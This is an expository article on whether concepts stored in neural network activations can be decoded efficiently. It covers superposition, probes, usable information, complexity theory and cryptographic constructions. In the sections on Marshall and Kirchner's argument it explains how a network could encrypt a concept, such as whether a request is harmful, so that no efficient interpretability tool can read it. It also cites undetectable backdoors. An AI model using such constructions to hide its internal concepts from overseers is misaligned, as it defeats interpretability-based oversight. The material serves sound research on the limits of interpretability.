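# The computational hardness of decoding concepts from neural network activations

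## Activations, features and what counts as decoding

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work back from these numbers to concepts that people recognise, such as "this text is in French". The open question for complexity theory, the study of how much computing time problems need, is whether a fast algorithm can do this, or whether a network could fully represent a concept in a form that no fast algorithm can extract. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argued that networks which pack information very efficiently are likely to be very hard to read. Work on sparse features, meaning properties of which only a few are present in any one input, suggests otherwise. Part of the disagreement arises because "decoding" refers to at least four different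 tasks.

### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each neuron in a layer produces one number per input, so a layer with d neurons turns a sentence or a picture into a list of d numbers, the layer's activation vector for that input.

A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value. For example, a feature might be 1 if a text mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't, or it might be a score for how positive the text's tone is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text. A feature's value depends only on the text, so the feature exists whether or not any network represents it.

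That definition is broad, and interpretability researchers usually mean something narrower. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) objected to such a broad definition because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They also considered counting only properties that people understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered and chemists had not. They settled loosely on properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The choice of definition matters for hardness because an arbitrary function of the input can be very hard to compute even from the input itself, in which case a decoder's failure to compute it is not evidence about the network.

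Much of the theory assumes that layers store features in a particular way, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature i has a feature direction aᵢ, a fixed list of d numbers, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₘaₘ

Here f₁ to fₘ are the values of the m features on a given input. The directions form the columns of a matrix A, called the dictionary, which shortens the formula to h = Af. Only the step from the features to h is linear. Whether a text is sarcastic, for example, is a complicated function of its words, which the earlier layers have to compute. As part of the evidence for such directions, Elhage and colleagues cite a well-known result on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words in a language model. The vector for "king" minus the vector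 for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. A layer can store many more features this way, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues found superposition in small networks they trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

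The price of overlap is interference. A linear decoder estimates feature i as a weighted sum of the activations. If bᵢ is its list of weights, then by the formula above its reading is

bᵢ·h = fᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of fⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with the weights. Sparsity matters because fewer active features means fewer interference terms. An input is k-sparse if at most k features are active on it. Garg and colleagues treat a small k as the natural case for language, since any one text expresses only a small fraction of all possible concepts.

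Superposition is different from the more familiar observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation to show the difference. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature, and the space is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original values. A linear decoder can therefore recover both features without error, even though neither can be read from a single neuron.

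Overlap can also destroy information, and no decoder can recover it, however long it runs. Another example from Shi and colleagues has three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. A decoder can measure the overlap of h with each direction and set negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. If only one feature is active, this returns its exact value and zero for the other two. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when nothing is active. Computational hardness instead concerns cases where the information is still in the activation vector but takes a lot of computation to extract.

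### Four tasks with one name

Marshall and Kirchner use "decoding" in its most demanding sense. A decoder takes the code of an input, here the activation vector, and recovers the original input, "or what information about the input has been conserved". The second half of the definition is needed because layers discard information. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may retain nothing about the wallpaper, so a decoder can't be expected to recover it. Read literally, though, an algorithm that merely copied the activation vector would satisfy this half, because the vector is itself a complete record of whatever the layer kept. To rule this out, the definition must require the decoder to give its answer in terms of the input.

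Reading one named concept is a much smaller job. Researchers choose the concept beforehand, collect inputs with labels ("French", "not French"), record the activation vector for each, and fit a decoder that predicts the label. If the decoder is linear, it is a linear probe. The labels are all the help it gets; nobody has to know the feature direction or what else the layer stores. Success means good predictions on fresh inputs. For a yes-or-no concept the share of correct answers will do. For values on a scale, the usual measure is the coefficient of determination:

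R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the decoder) / (variance of the feature)

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0.

A third task is to recover the values of all active features at once when the dictionary is known. The decoder receives h and A and has to return the whole list f. With more features than neurons, the equation h = Af has infinitely many solutions, so the decoder needs the further knowledge that the true list is sparse. Garg and colleagues state success as follows. A decoder g recovers feature i to within ε on a set S of inputs if

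|g(h) − fᵢ| < ε for every input in S

and S is normally the set of all k-sparse inputs. A single bad input in S is enough for failure, whereas R² averages over a distribution of inputs and forgives rare mistakes. The definition leaves open what sort of algorithm g is. It may be a linear decoder, or it may be something like basis pursuit, which picks, among all feature values that explain the activations, those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Linear decoders need considerably wider layers for the same job.

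The dictionary of a trained network is unknown, and finding it is a separate task. The decoder sees only a large sample of activation vectors. It succeeds if it returns the feature directions up to their order, sign and scale, since h stays the same if a direction doubles in length while the feature's values halve. The best-known attempt uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale. They distinguish identifying the directions from reading the features' values, because a decoder may recover the values well even when the data don't determine the dictionary. They also distinguish both from showing that the network uses a direction, which requires changing the activations and observing the output.

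Success on one task carries over to another only in some cases. Anyone who can recover the whole input can also read any concept that is quick to compute from it, but being able to read a concept doesn't imply being able to recover the input. For example, a layer could store a scrambled copy of a message next to an unscrambled digit for the message's language. The message might be infeasible to recover even though a probe could easily read the language. A proof that inputs are hard to recover therefore doesn't show whether any particular concept is hard to decode. The optimistic results have a similar gap, because someone who can't find the dictionary can't use a fast method that requires it.

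### Two features on one neuron

Shi and colleagues show that the choice of decoder and success criterion matters even in a layer with a single neuron. In their example, two independent features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features' directions are +1 and −1, so the neuron's activation is h = f₁ − f₂.

A ReLU decoder reads f₁ as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise; for f₂ it does the same with −h. The best linear decoder for f₁ works out as p + h/2. At p = 0.05 the possible cases are these:

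| Active features | Share of inputs | h | ReLU reading of f₁ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| feature 1 only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| feature 2 only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel and its output is off by 1. Its mean squared error is therefore p² = 0.0025. The feature's variance is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.947. R² approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

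The linear decoder's R² is exactly 0.5 for every p. The features f₁ and f₂ contribute equally to the variation in h, so half of that variation is interference. Making the features rarer doesn't raise R², because signal and interference become rarer together.

Whether f₁ counts as decodable from the same neuron depends on the criterion. If S contains all four cases, no decoder can recover f₁ with error below 0.5 on every input, because h = 0 stands for both "neither" and "both". If S contains only the inputs with at most one active feature, the ReLU decoder is exact. A linear probe as Garg and colleagues define it, which multiplies h by a fixed weight and adds no constant, is still off by at least 0.5 on one of those inputs. But if the aim is only to tell whether feature 1 is active, a linear reading with a threshold at h = 0.5 is right on 99.75 per cent of all inputs, compared with 95 per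 cent for always answering "inactive". Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score for a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

### Information and the cost of getting it out

Every decoder in that example is quick to run. To describe a layer that contains a concept that can be recovered only by an enormous computation, we need a measure of information that accounts for the computation required. Mutual information, the standard measure, does not. It is the amount by which knowing one quantity, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y, for an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since an observer with infinite computation could decrypt them. Decrypting them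 does not increase that mutual information, because the data processing inequality, a theorem, states that no computation on X can raise its mutual information with Y.

Their remedy is to decide in advance which predictors the observer may use. Call this family V. Each member of V takes a value of X and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. The uncertainty about Y that remains given X, written H_V(Y|X), is then the smallest average "surprise" that any member of V can achieve, where the surprise is −log of the probability that the predictor gave to the value that actually occurred. Usable information is the drop in this quantity when the observer gets to see X:

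I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty for the same family without any sight of X. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with errors of a fixed bell-curve shape, the result is R² times the variance of Y. The 0.5 from the one-neuron example is thus a measurement of usable information for an observer restricted to linear decoders.

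Once V is fixed, computation can create usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, V is a class of language-processing functions and Y is a label of a message. The encrypted text has almost no usable information about the label, and the decrypted text has more. They view the layers of a neural network the same way. The pixels of a photograph already contain all its information about whether it shows a dog, and computing good features from them makes that information available to simple predictors. Unlike mutual information, usable information can be high from X to Y and low from Y to X. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the idea to compare network representations, and notes that a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about it but low usable information.

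The drawback of this remedy is that the amount of information in a layer depends on V, which someone has to choose. For the question of hardness, the natural choice is the family of all polynomial-time predictors. With this choice, the precise form of the pessimistic claim is that a layer can have high mutual information with a concept but almost no usable information about it, even for this very large family.

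### What "fast" and "hard" mean

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps. Trying every on-off combination of 100 features takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, which is more than 10³⁰. The definition is a crude stand-in for "fast", since n⁵⁰ is also polynomial, but theorists use it because it doesn't depend on the type of computer or the programming style.

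Many problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. Basu and Sabin (2026) give Sudoku as an everyday example in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, gives a larger hypothetical example in which a boss asks an employee to find a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for all of those problems.

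Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent, after two AI-generated proofs had moved the estimate in opposite directions. One proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and the other refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held, roughly, that a standard NP-hard problem requires exponential time. A theorem that some decoding problem is NP-hard still rules out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP, but it is a weaker guarantee of astronomical running times than it was before the refutation. Basu and Sabin point out that a proof that P = NP need not provide a method fast enough to be useful.

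NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. It means that, if P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on at least some instances of the problem, and it is compatible with an algorithm that is right on nearly every instance anyone will meet. Average-case hardness is the stronger property. It comes with a stated distribution of instances, and it means that every fast algorithm fails on most instances drawn from that distribution. Marshall and Kirchner acknowledge that for the codes of neural networks in general, the average-case hardness of decoding is unknown. (The worst case over inputs in the criterion of Garg and colleagues, and the average in R², concern a decoder's accuracy. A decoder can be accurate on every input and still take a million years.)

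Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, in the form of one-way functions, which are fast to compute but which no fast algorithm can invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, because computing the product is fast but recovering the primes from it is, so far as is publicly known, slow on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP could be true without one-way functions existing, because problems could be hard in the worst case and easy on average. New ideas could also break particular candidates. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a joint statement by US security agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, though without an immediate and widespread threat. If a proof that decoding is hard relies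 on a one-way function, its conclusion is subject to the same uncertainty.

### One decoder for every network, or one for each

Hardness also depends on whether the decoder can be prepared for a particular network in advance. A universal decoder receives a description of the network, or its dictionary, along with the activation vector, and must work for any network. If the decoder is built for one network, most of the computation can be done beforehand. For example, fitting a linear probe to labelled examples may take days, but each reading afterwards takes only d multiplications and a sum. A proof that no universal decoder is fast therefore doesn't rule out a fast decoder for each individual network.

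Public-key encryption shows how a fast decoder could exist for a single network and still be too hard to find in reasonable time. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and whoever has the matching private key can decrypt it quickly. A fast decoder therefore exists for every public key, but cryptographers assume that finding it is hard. Labelled examples don't help, because anyone with the public key can already generate as many pairs of message and ciphertext as they like. If a network's layer computed such a cipher, a decoder with the private key built in could read the message quickly. Under that assumption, researchers who had only the network's weights and unlimited labelled data could not find such a decoder in reasonable time.

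A network of fixed size with a fixed maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so a lookup table of answers would formally count as a constant-time decoder. Theorists therefore state their results for families of networks that grow without limit, and in a theorem, a decoder "for one network" means a separate decoder for each size in one fixed family. Such a theorem describes how the number of decoding steps grows with network size. A bare statement about polynomial time doesn't give the number of steps for a layer with, say, 4,096 neurons, which has to be estimated separately.

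## The argument that an optimal code defeats every fast decoder

The argument starts from Marshall and Kirchner's conjecture that a network's code becomes harder to interpret as it approaches the Shannon limit, the smallest number of bits that can carry a given amount of information. People decipher an unfamiliar code by using its redundancy, the regularities that the message doesn't need. If someone replaces each letter of an English text with a symbol, for example, the most common symbol probably stands for E. A code at the limit has no such regularities. If a layer has 2ᴺ possible states and carries N bits of information, all its states must be equally likely. A long record of its activations then looks like a series of coin tosses, and a search for clusters, correlations or recurring directions would find nothing.

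That would stop a researcher who has only the activations. Someone who also knows the inputs could still fit a probe to labelled examples, because activations can look random and yet follow a simple rule. Marshall and Kirchner therefore use information theory to work out how tightly a layer could pack its features, and cryptography to describe a layer that no fast decoder can read.

### How few neurons an optimal code needs

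Suppose a layer has to store m independent features, each of which is inactive on a fraction S of inputs. When a feature is active, it takes a random value that needs H bits to write down. Recording one feature then has two costs. The first is the cost of recording whether the feature is active at all, which averages

h(S) = −S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)

bits. The value itself costs H bits, but only on the fraction 1 − S of inputs where the feature is active. All m features together therefore carry m[h(S) + (1 − S)H] bits. If each neuron stores numbers with the same precision as the features, d neurons hold dH bits. An optimal code fills them exactly:

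dH = m[h(S) + (1 − S)H]

Dividing both sides by mH gives the compression rate R, the number of neurons needed per feature:

R = d/m = 1 − S + h(S)/H

The derivation assumes that an active feature is almost never exactly 0, so that a zero can stand for "inactive".

For features that are inactive 95 per cent of the time and have 16-bit values, h(0.95) is about 0.286, so R is 0.05 + 0.286/16, or about 0.068. An optimal code could therefore store 1,000 such features in 68 neurons. If the features were always active, R would be 1 and the layer would need 1,000 neurons. Marshall and Kirchner suggest that R is roughly 1 − S when H is 16 or 32 bits. This approximation is loose for very sparse features. In this example it gives 50 neurons, while the full calculation gives 68 at 16 bits and 59 at 32 bits.

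The formula fit the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues well, except in stretches where the networks had learned a more robust but suboptimal code. Small networks can therefore come close to the optimal number of neurons. But R measures only capacity and puts no lower limit on the time a decoder needs.

### A network that computes a one-way function

The cryptographic part of the argument uses a network with a specific task. It receives a prime number p, a number g and an exponent x between 1 and p − 1, and it has to output gˣ mod p, the remainder after dividing gˣ by p. The number g must be a primitive element, which means that its powers run through every number from 1 to p − 1 before they repeat. With p = 23 and g = 5, the powers are:

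| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5ˣ mod 23 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 22 |
| **x** | **12** | **13** | **14** | **15** | **16** | **17** | **18** | **19** | **20** | **21** | **22** |
| 5ˣ mod 23 | 18 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 1 |

Computing the output is fast, because repeated squaring skips most of the powers. For x = 6, 5² is 25, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Squaring this remainder gives 4 for 5⁴, and multiplying the remainders for 5⁴ and 5² gives 4 × 2 = 8 for 5⁶. An exponent with 2,048 binary digits takes at most about 4,096 multiplications. A neural network can do the same calculation because its neurons can act as logic gates. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1.

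Next, Marshall and Kirchner require the code in the final layer to be optimal, meaning that the layer may keep only the bits the task needs. It therefore holds the answer and no "leaks" about the input. For x = 6, the layer might consist of five neurons that encode 8 in binary as 01000.

No information about x is lost, because every number from 1 to 22 appears exactly once in the table. The decoder must know both p and g, since 8 would correspond to x = 20 if g were 7. Given both, 8 can only come from x = 6. A decoder with unlimited time could find x by trying every exponent, but for a 2,048-bit prime it would have to try up to about 2²⁰⁴⁸ of them.

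Finding x from gˣ mod p is the discrete logarithm problem. Cryptographers have relied on its difficulty for decades, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. A fast decoder for the final layer would be such a method. If the problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, no fast decoder exists, and labelled examples can't help, just as they can't help an attacker break public-key encryption.

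### Why nearly every input is hard

Marshall and Kirchner conclude that fast decoders fail on this code "almost always", not just in the worst case, because cryptographers believe that discrete logarithms are hard on average for well-chosen primes. A property called random self-reducibility makes this belief more plausible than it would be for most problems. It means that, for a fixed p and g, discrete logarithms can't be hard for a few values of x and easy for the rest.

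The reason is that anyone can disguise a hard instance as a random one. Suppose a decoder fails on 8 but works on some other values. Pick a random exponent r, say 9, and multiply 8 by 5⁹ = 11. The result is 88, which leaves 19 when divided by 23. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the exponent of 19 is x + 9. If the decoder works on 19, it returns 15, and subtracting 9 gives x = 6. (If the subtraction gives zero or less, add 22, since the powers repeat after 22 steps.)

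Because r is random, the disguised number is equally likely to be any of the 22, whatever the original was. A decoder that works on only 1 per cent of values will therefore succeed after 100 attempts on average, and each answer is quick to check by computing the power. So if no fast decoder works on all values, none works on even 1 per cent, because repeated attempts would turn it into a fast decoder for all of them. The same holds for any share that doesn't shrink faster than a polynomial as the numbers grow.

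This argument covers different values of x for one prime, but it doesn't carry over from one prime to another. If p − 1 has only small prime factors, a method known since the 1970s finds x quickly by computing its remainder for each factor separately and combining the results. Marshall and Kirchner therefore restrict the task to primes for which cryptographers believe the problem is hard.

### A bit that leaks and a bit that doesn't

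Although x as a whole is hard to recover, it is easy to compute whether x is even or odd. Raising the number in the layer to the power (p − 1)/2, which is 11 in the example, gives 1 modulo p if x is even and p − 1 if x is odd. For 8, working modulo 23, 8² = 18, 8⁴ = 2 and 8⁸ = 4, so 8¹¹ = 8⁸ × 8² × 8 = 4 × 18 × 8 = 576 = 1, which means x is even.

The test works because 5¹¹ mod 23 is 22, which is equivalent to −1, so (5ˣ)¹¹ = (5¹¹)ˣ = (−1)ˣ. For a prime with 2,048 binary digits, the test takes a few thousand multiplications. If the concept were "x is even", the layer would have a fast decoder even though nobody could recover x.

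Other bits of x are as hard to read as the whole. Suppose a decoder could tell whether the exponent of a number is in the lower half of its range (1 to 11) or in the upper half (12 to 22). Together with the parity test, it could then recover x completely:

1. The parity test on 8 shows that x is even, so its last binary digit is 0.
2. An even exponent means that 8 has square roots mod 23, which are quick to compute. They are 10 and 13. One of them is 5 to the power x/2, and the other has an exponent 11 higher.
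3. The decoder puts the exponent of 10 in the lower half, so 10 is the root with exponent x/2.
4. The parity test on 10 gives "odd", so the next digit is 1. Dividing by 5 lowers the exponent by one and leaves 2.
5. The square roots of 2 are 5 and 18, and the decoder picks 5. The parity test gives "odd" again, so the next digit is 1. Dividing by 5 leaves 1, whose exponent is 0, and the procedure stops.

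The digits from last to first are 0, 1 and 1, so x is 110 in binary, or 6. Each round recovers one digit of x, so 2,048 digits take about 2,048 rounds. A fast way to read this one bit would therefore solve the discrete logarithm problem.

Cryptographers call a bit with this property hard-core. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proved in the 1980s that even a decoder that predicted the half only slightly better than a coin toss would be enough to recover x.

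### Hiding a concept

The parity test shows that a layer can hide its input without hiding every concept. Marshall and Kirchner therefore describe a second version, in which the network computes a public-key encryption of its input. The scheme must make every bit of the message hard to recover on average, so a fast decoder that could recover even one bit from the encrypted activations would break it.

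The scheme must use a public key because researchers can see the network's weights. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who found the key in the weights could decrypt the layer. The encryption must also be randomised. If a given message always produced the same ciphertext, a researcher could encrypt a few likely messages and compare the results with the activations. The network therefore needs random bits in its input.

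A concept may depend on many bits at once, so hiding each bit separately isn't enough. A ciphertext could hide two bits individually and still reveal whether they are equal. Under semantic security, a stronger requirement from cryptography, the ciphertext doesn't help a fast algorithm work out any property of the message except its length. With a semantically secure scheme, the argument covers every concept that is quick to compute from the input.

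The discrete exponential alone can also hide a single concept. Suppose the early layers compute a yes-or-no concept b, such as whether a text is in French, and the input includes a random number r. The network outputs gʳ mod p and one more bit, which is b if r is in the lower half of its range and the opposite of b if r is in the upper half. For example, with p = 23 and g = 5, r = 6 gives 8 and leaves b unchanged, while r = 14 gives 13 and flips b.

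An observer with unlimited time can find r from the first output and undo the flip, so the layer fully determines whether the text is in French. A fast decoder can't do better than guessing from how common French texts are, because doing better would require predicting a hard-core bit of r. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the layer has full mutual information with the concept but almost no usable information about it, even for the family of all polynomial-time predictors.

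Unlike the encryption version, this construction has no private key, and nobody is known to have a fast decoder for it.

### What optimality contributes

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these constructions show that a layer can fully represent a concept that no fast decoder can extract from it. They are much weaker evidence for Marshall and Kirchner's conjecture about efficient codes in general.

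The difficulty comes from the function the network computes, since the final layer holds gˣ because the task is to output gˣ. If the task were to output x instead, an optimal final layer would hold x in plain binary and anyone could read it. For a fixed p and g, x and gˣ each take one of p − 1 values, so both final layers need the same number of bits and both codes are optimal. An earlier layer of the original network could store x in plain form without wasting any capacity, because x determines the answer.

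Redundancy alone does not make the layer readable either. If a network wrote each binary digit of gˣ three times, it would use three times the necessary capacity, but x would be just as hard to find. The proof uses optimality only to rule out spare neurons in the final layer, which could carry a copy of x from the input for a decoder to read. It does not use the compression rate R, sparse features or superposition.

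The proof also gives the decoder access only to the final layer. The network receives x as an input, so a researcher who can inspect the whole network can read x in the first layers. In the French example, some earlier layer has to compute b before the network can obscure it, and b may be easy to read there. A concept would be hidden from someone who sees every layer only if no layer represented it in a readable form, which is a much stronger condition than the proof establishes.

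The network also never uses x after computing gˣ. Interpretability researchers mostly care about concepts that influence what a network does next, such as whether a request is harmful. Later layers could run the parity test if they had to act differently for even and odd x. But to act on which half of the range x is in, they would have to extract that from the final layer's contents alone, which by assumption no network of reasonable size can do.

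Marshall and Kirchner's proof requires only that such a network exists, not that training would produce it. They think a network could very likely learn the discrete exponential up to large numbers, but they don't test this. They also expect noise during training to push networks towards redundant codes, and they measured some redundancy in trained networks. As further evidence that the general problem may be hard, they cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), which proved under cryptographic assumptions that networks can have properties that no efficient test can detect.

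### How the assumptions stand in December 2026

All of these results depend on unproven assumptions. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that cryptographers can prove for many public-key schemes that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains open. A proof of the assumptions would settle P versus NP, and Computational Complexity advised its readers not to expect AI to do so soon.

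The discrete logarithm version of the argument fails against a quantum computer. Shor proved in 1994 that quantum computers can find discrete logarithms in polynomial time. Khattar, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography*, split Shor's algorithm into a phase that depends only on the group and its generator, here p and g, and a phase that depends on the number to be decoded. Since p and g are fixed for a given network, a quantum decoder could complete the first phase in advance and reuse the result for each activation vector. For the 256-bit elliptic curve that major cryptocurrencies use, Khattar and colleagues estimate that 13 quantum computers linked by a quantum network could recover a private key in about 21 seconds. Quantum computers powerful enough for such attacks did not yet exist in December 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’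 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

On ordinary computers, the main changes in autumn 2026 concerned elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a discrete logarithm problem in which points on a curve take the place of numbers mod p. The best general methods had needed exponential time, about 2¹²⁸ operations for the widely used curve P-256. In late October, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers in Bochum built on the refutation to find a faster algorithm. Its expected running time for a curve over a b-bit prime field is

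2^O(b/(log b)^¼)

as kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reported. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than b, so the algorithm is subexponential, but it is still far from polynomial. The O also hides a constant that could be very large. Kanno, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through a related algorithm from Zhejiang University for P-256, and found that one of its steps alone would take far more computation than the older attack. Kanno saw no reason to lower the estimate of 2¹²⁸ operations.

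Marshall and Kirchner's proof uses a problem about numbers mod p, for which mathematicians have had subexponential algorithms for decades. Cryptographers compensate with longer keys. The Bochum result therefore brings elliptic curves closer to that situation and does not undermine the assumption that the proof needs.

There may also be stronger attacks that nobody has published. In early December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory alongside the joint statement about discoveries by AI companies. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", based on the advisory's list of algorithms to look for. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum hardware. The list didn't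 single out RSA, the encryption system based on factoring, and the only systems it included that use discrete logarithms mod p were outdated ones. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance favoured the same alternatives, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack.

Cook (2026), in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, described a more specific rumour that an n-bit curve provides n/3 bits of security instead of n/2. An attack on a 256-bit curve would then take about 2⁸⁵ operations instead of 2¹²⁸, a reduction by a factor of roughly seven trillion. That would matter a great deal to anyone who relies on such a curve, but 2 to the power n/3 is still exponential in n, so the attack wouldn't provide a polynomial-time decoder.

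Lattice problems are the main alternative for the encryption version of the argument, because cryptographers designed lattice schemes to resist quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of its Claude model. Three support the security of lattice encryption, and the fourth gives a new quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. Martin reported that a review panel of cryptographers found no new attack for ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in the standards.

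The quantum attack is also close to fast by theorists' standards but far too slow to use in practice. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Yet the panel estimated that even at the standards' lowest security level, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. If a network encrypted a concept with one of these schemes, a theorist might come close to calling the layer decodable by a quantum computer, even though no real machine could decode it.

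More cryptographic assumptions may prove false. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, wrote that it would be astonishing luck if every current cryptographic protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unscathed. Marshall and Kirchner's argument doesn't require them all to survive, because any function that is one-way on average can replace the discrete exponential. The encryption version needs only one secure public-key scheme.

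## Tasks proved hard in the worst case

The cryptographic argument concerns networks that compute a special function, and it assumes that one-way functions exist. Complexity theorists have proved that more ordinary decoding tasks are hard in the worst case under weaker assumptions, usually only that P ≠ NP. These tasks are reading all active features when the dictionary is known, finding an unknown dictionary, and recovering a network's input.

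Each proof is a reduction, a fast procedure that turns any instance of an NP-hard problem into a decoding instance with an equivalent answer. A fast decoder that worked on every instance would also solve the NP-hard problem quickly. But the reduction produces only certain kinds of instances, which may look nothing like those from a trained layer.

### The sparsest explanation of an activation vector

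Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, studied the case of a known dictionary. The decoder receives the dictionary A, an activation vector h and a tolerance ε. It must find the feature values f with the fewest non-zero entries such that Af is within distance ε of h.

Finding the fewest dictionary columns that combine to give an activation vector is NP-hard, by a reduction from exact cover by triples. In that problem, the task is to decide whether some of the triples in a list together contain every element of a set exactly once. Suppose the elements are 1 to 6 and the triples are 123, 456 and 234. Each triple becomes a column of the dictionary, with a 1 for each element it contains and a 0 for the others. The activation vector to explain is all ones.

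| Element | 123 | 456 | 234 | Target h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns add up to the target, so f = (1, 1, 0) is a solution with two active features, and 123 and 456 form an exact cover.

The same holds for any number of elements d. Each column has only three ones, so it takes at least d/3 columns to reach every row. With exactly d/3 columns, no two can overlap, because an overlap would leave some row with only zeros, which cannot add up to 1. A solution with d/3 columns therefore exists only if there is an exact cover. Allowing an error below 1 does not change this, since a single uncovered element causes an error of 1.

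The difficulty comes from asking for few columns. If the triples are instead 123, 145, 246 and 356, there is no exact cover, because any two of them share an element. But every element is in exactly two triples, so giving all four columns the value ½ produces the target. Ordinary linear algebra finds this solution quickly, but the solution has four active features, while an exact cover would have two. A decoder that tried every combination would need about 10¹³⁹ attempts to find out whether any 100 of 1,000 columns form an exact cover.

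Decoding stays NP-hard under some natural restrictions on the features. *An SDP Relaxation for the Sparse Integer Least Squares Problem* (2022) uses exact cover by triples to prove this for whole-number feature values. *Sparse Solutions to Nonnegative Linear Systems and Applications* (2015) covers a case closer to interpretability, in which no feature value is negative and the decoder knows that a k-sparse explanation exists. It proves that finding an explanation with relative error below ε is NP-hard if the number of active features has to grow more slowly than k ln(1/ε).

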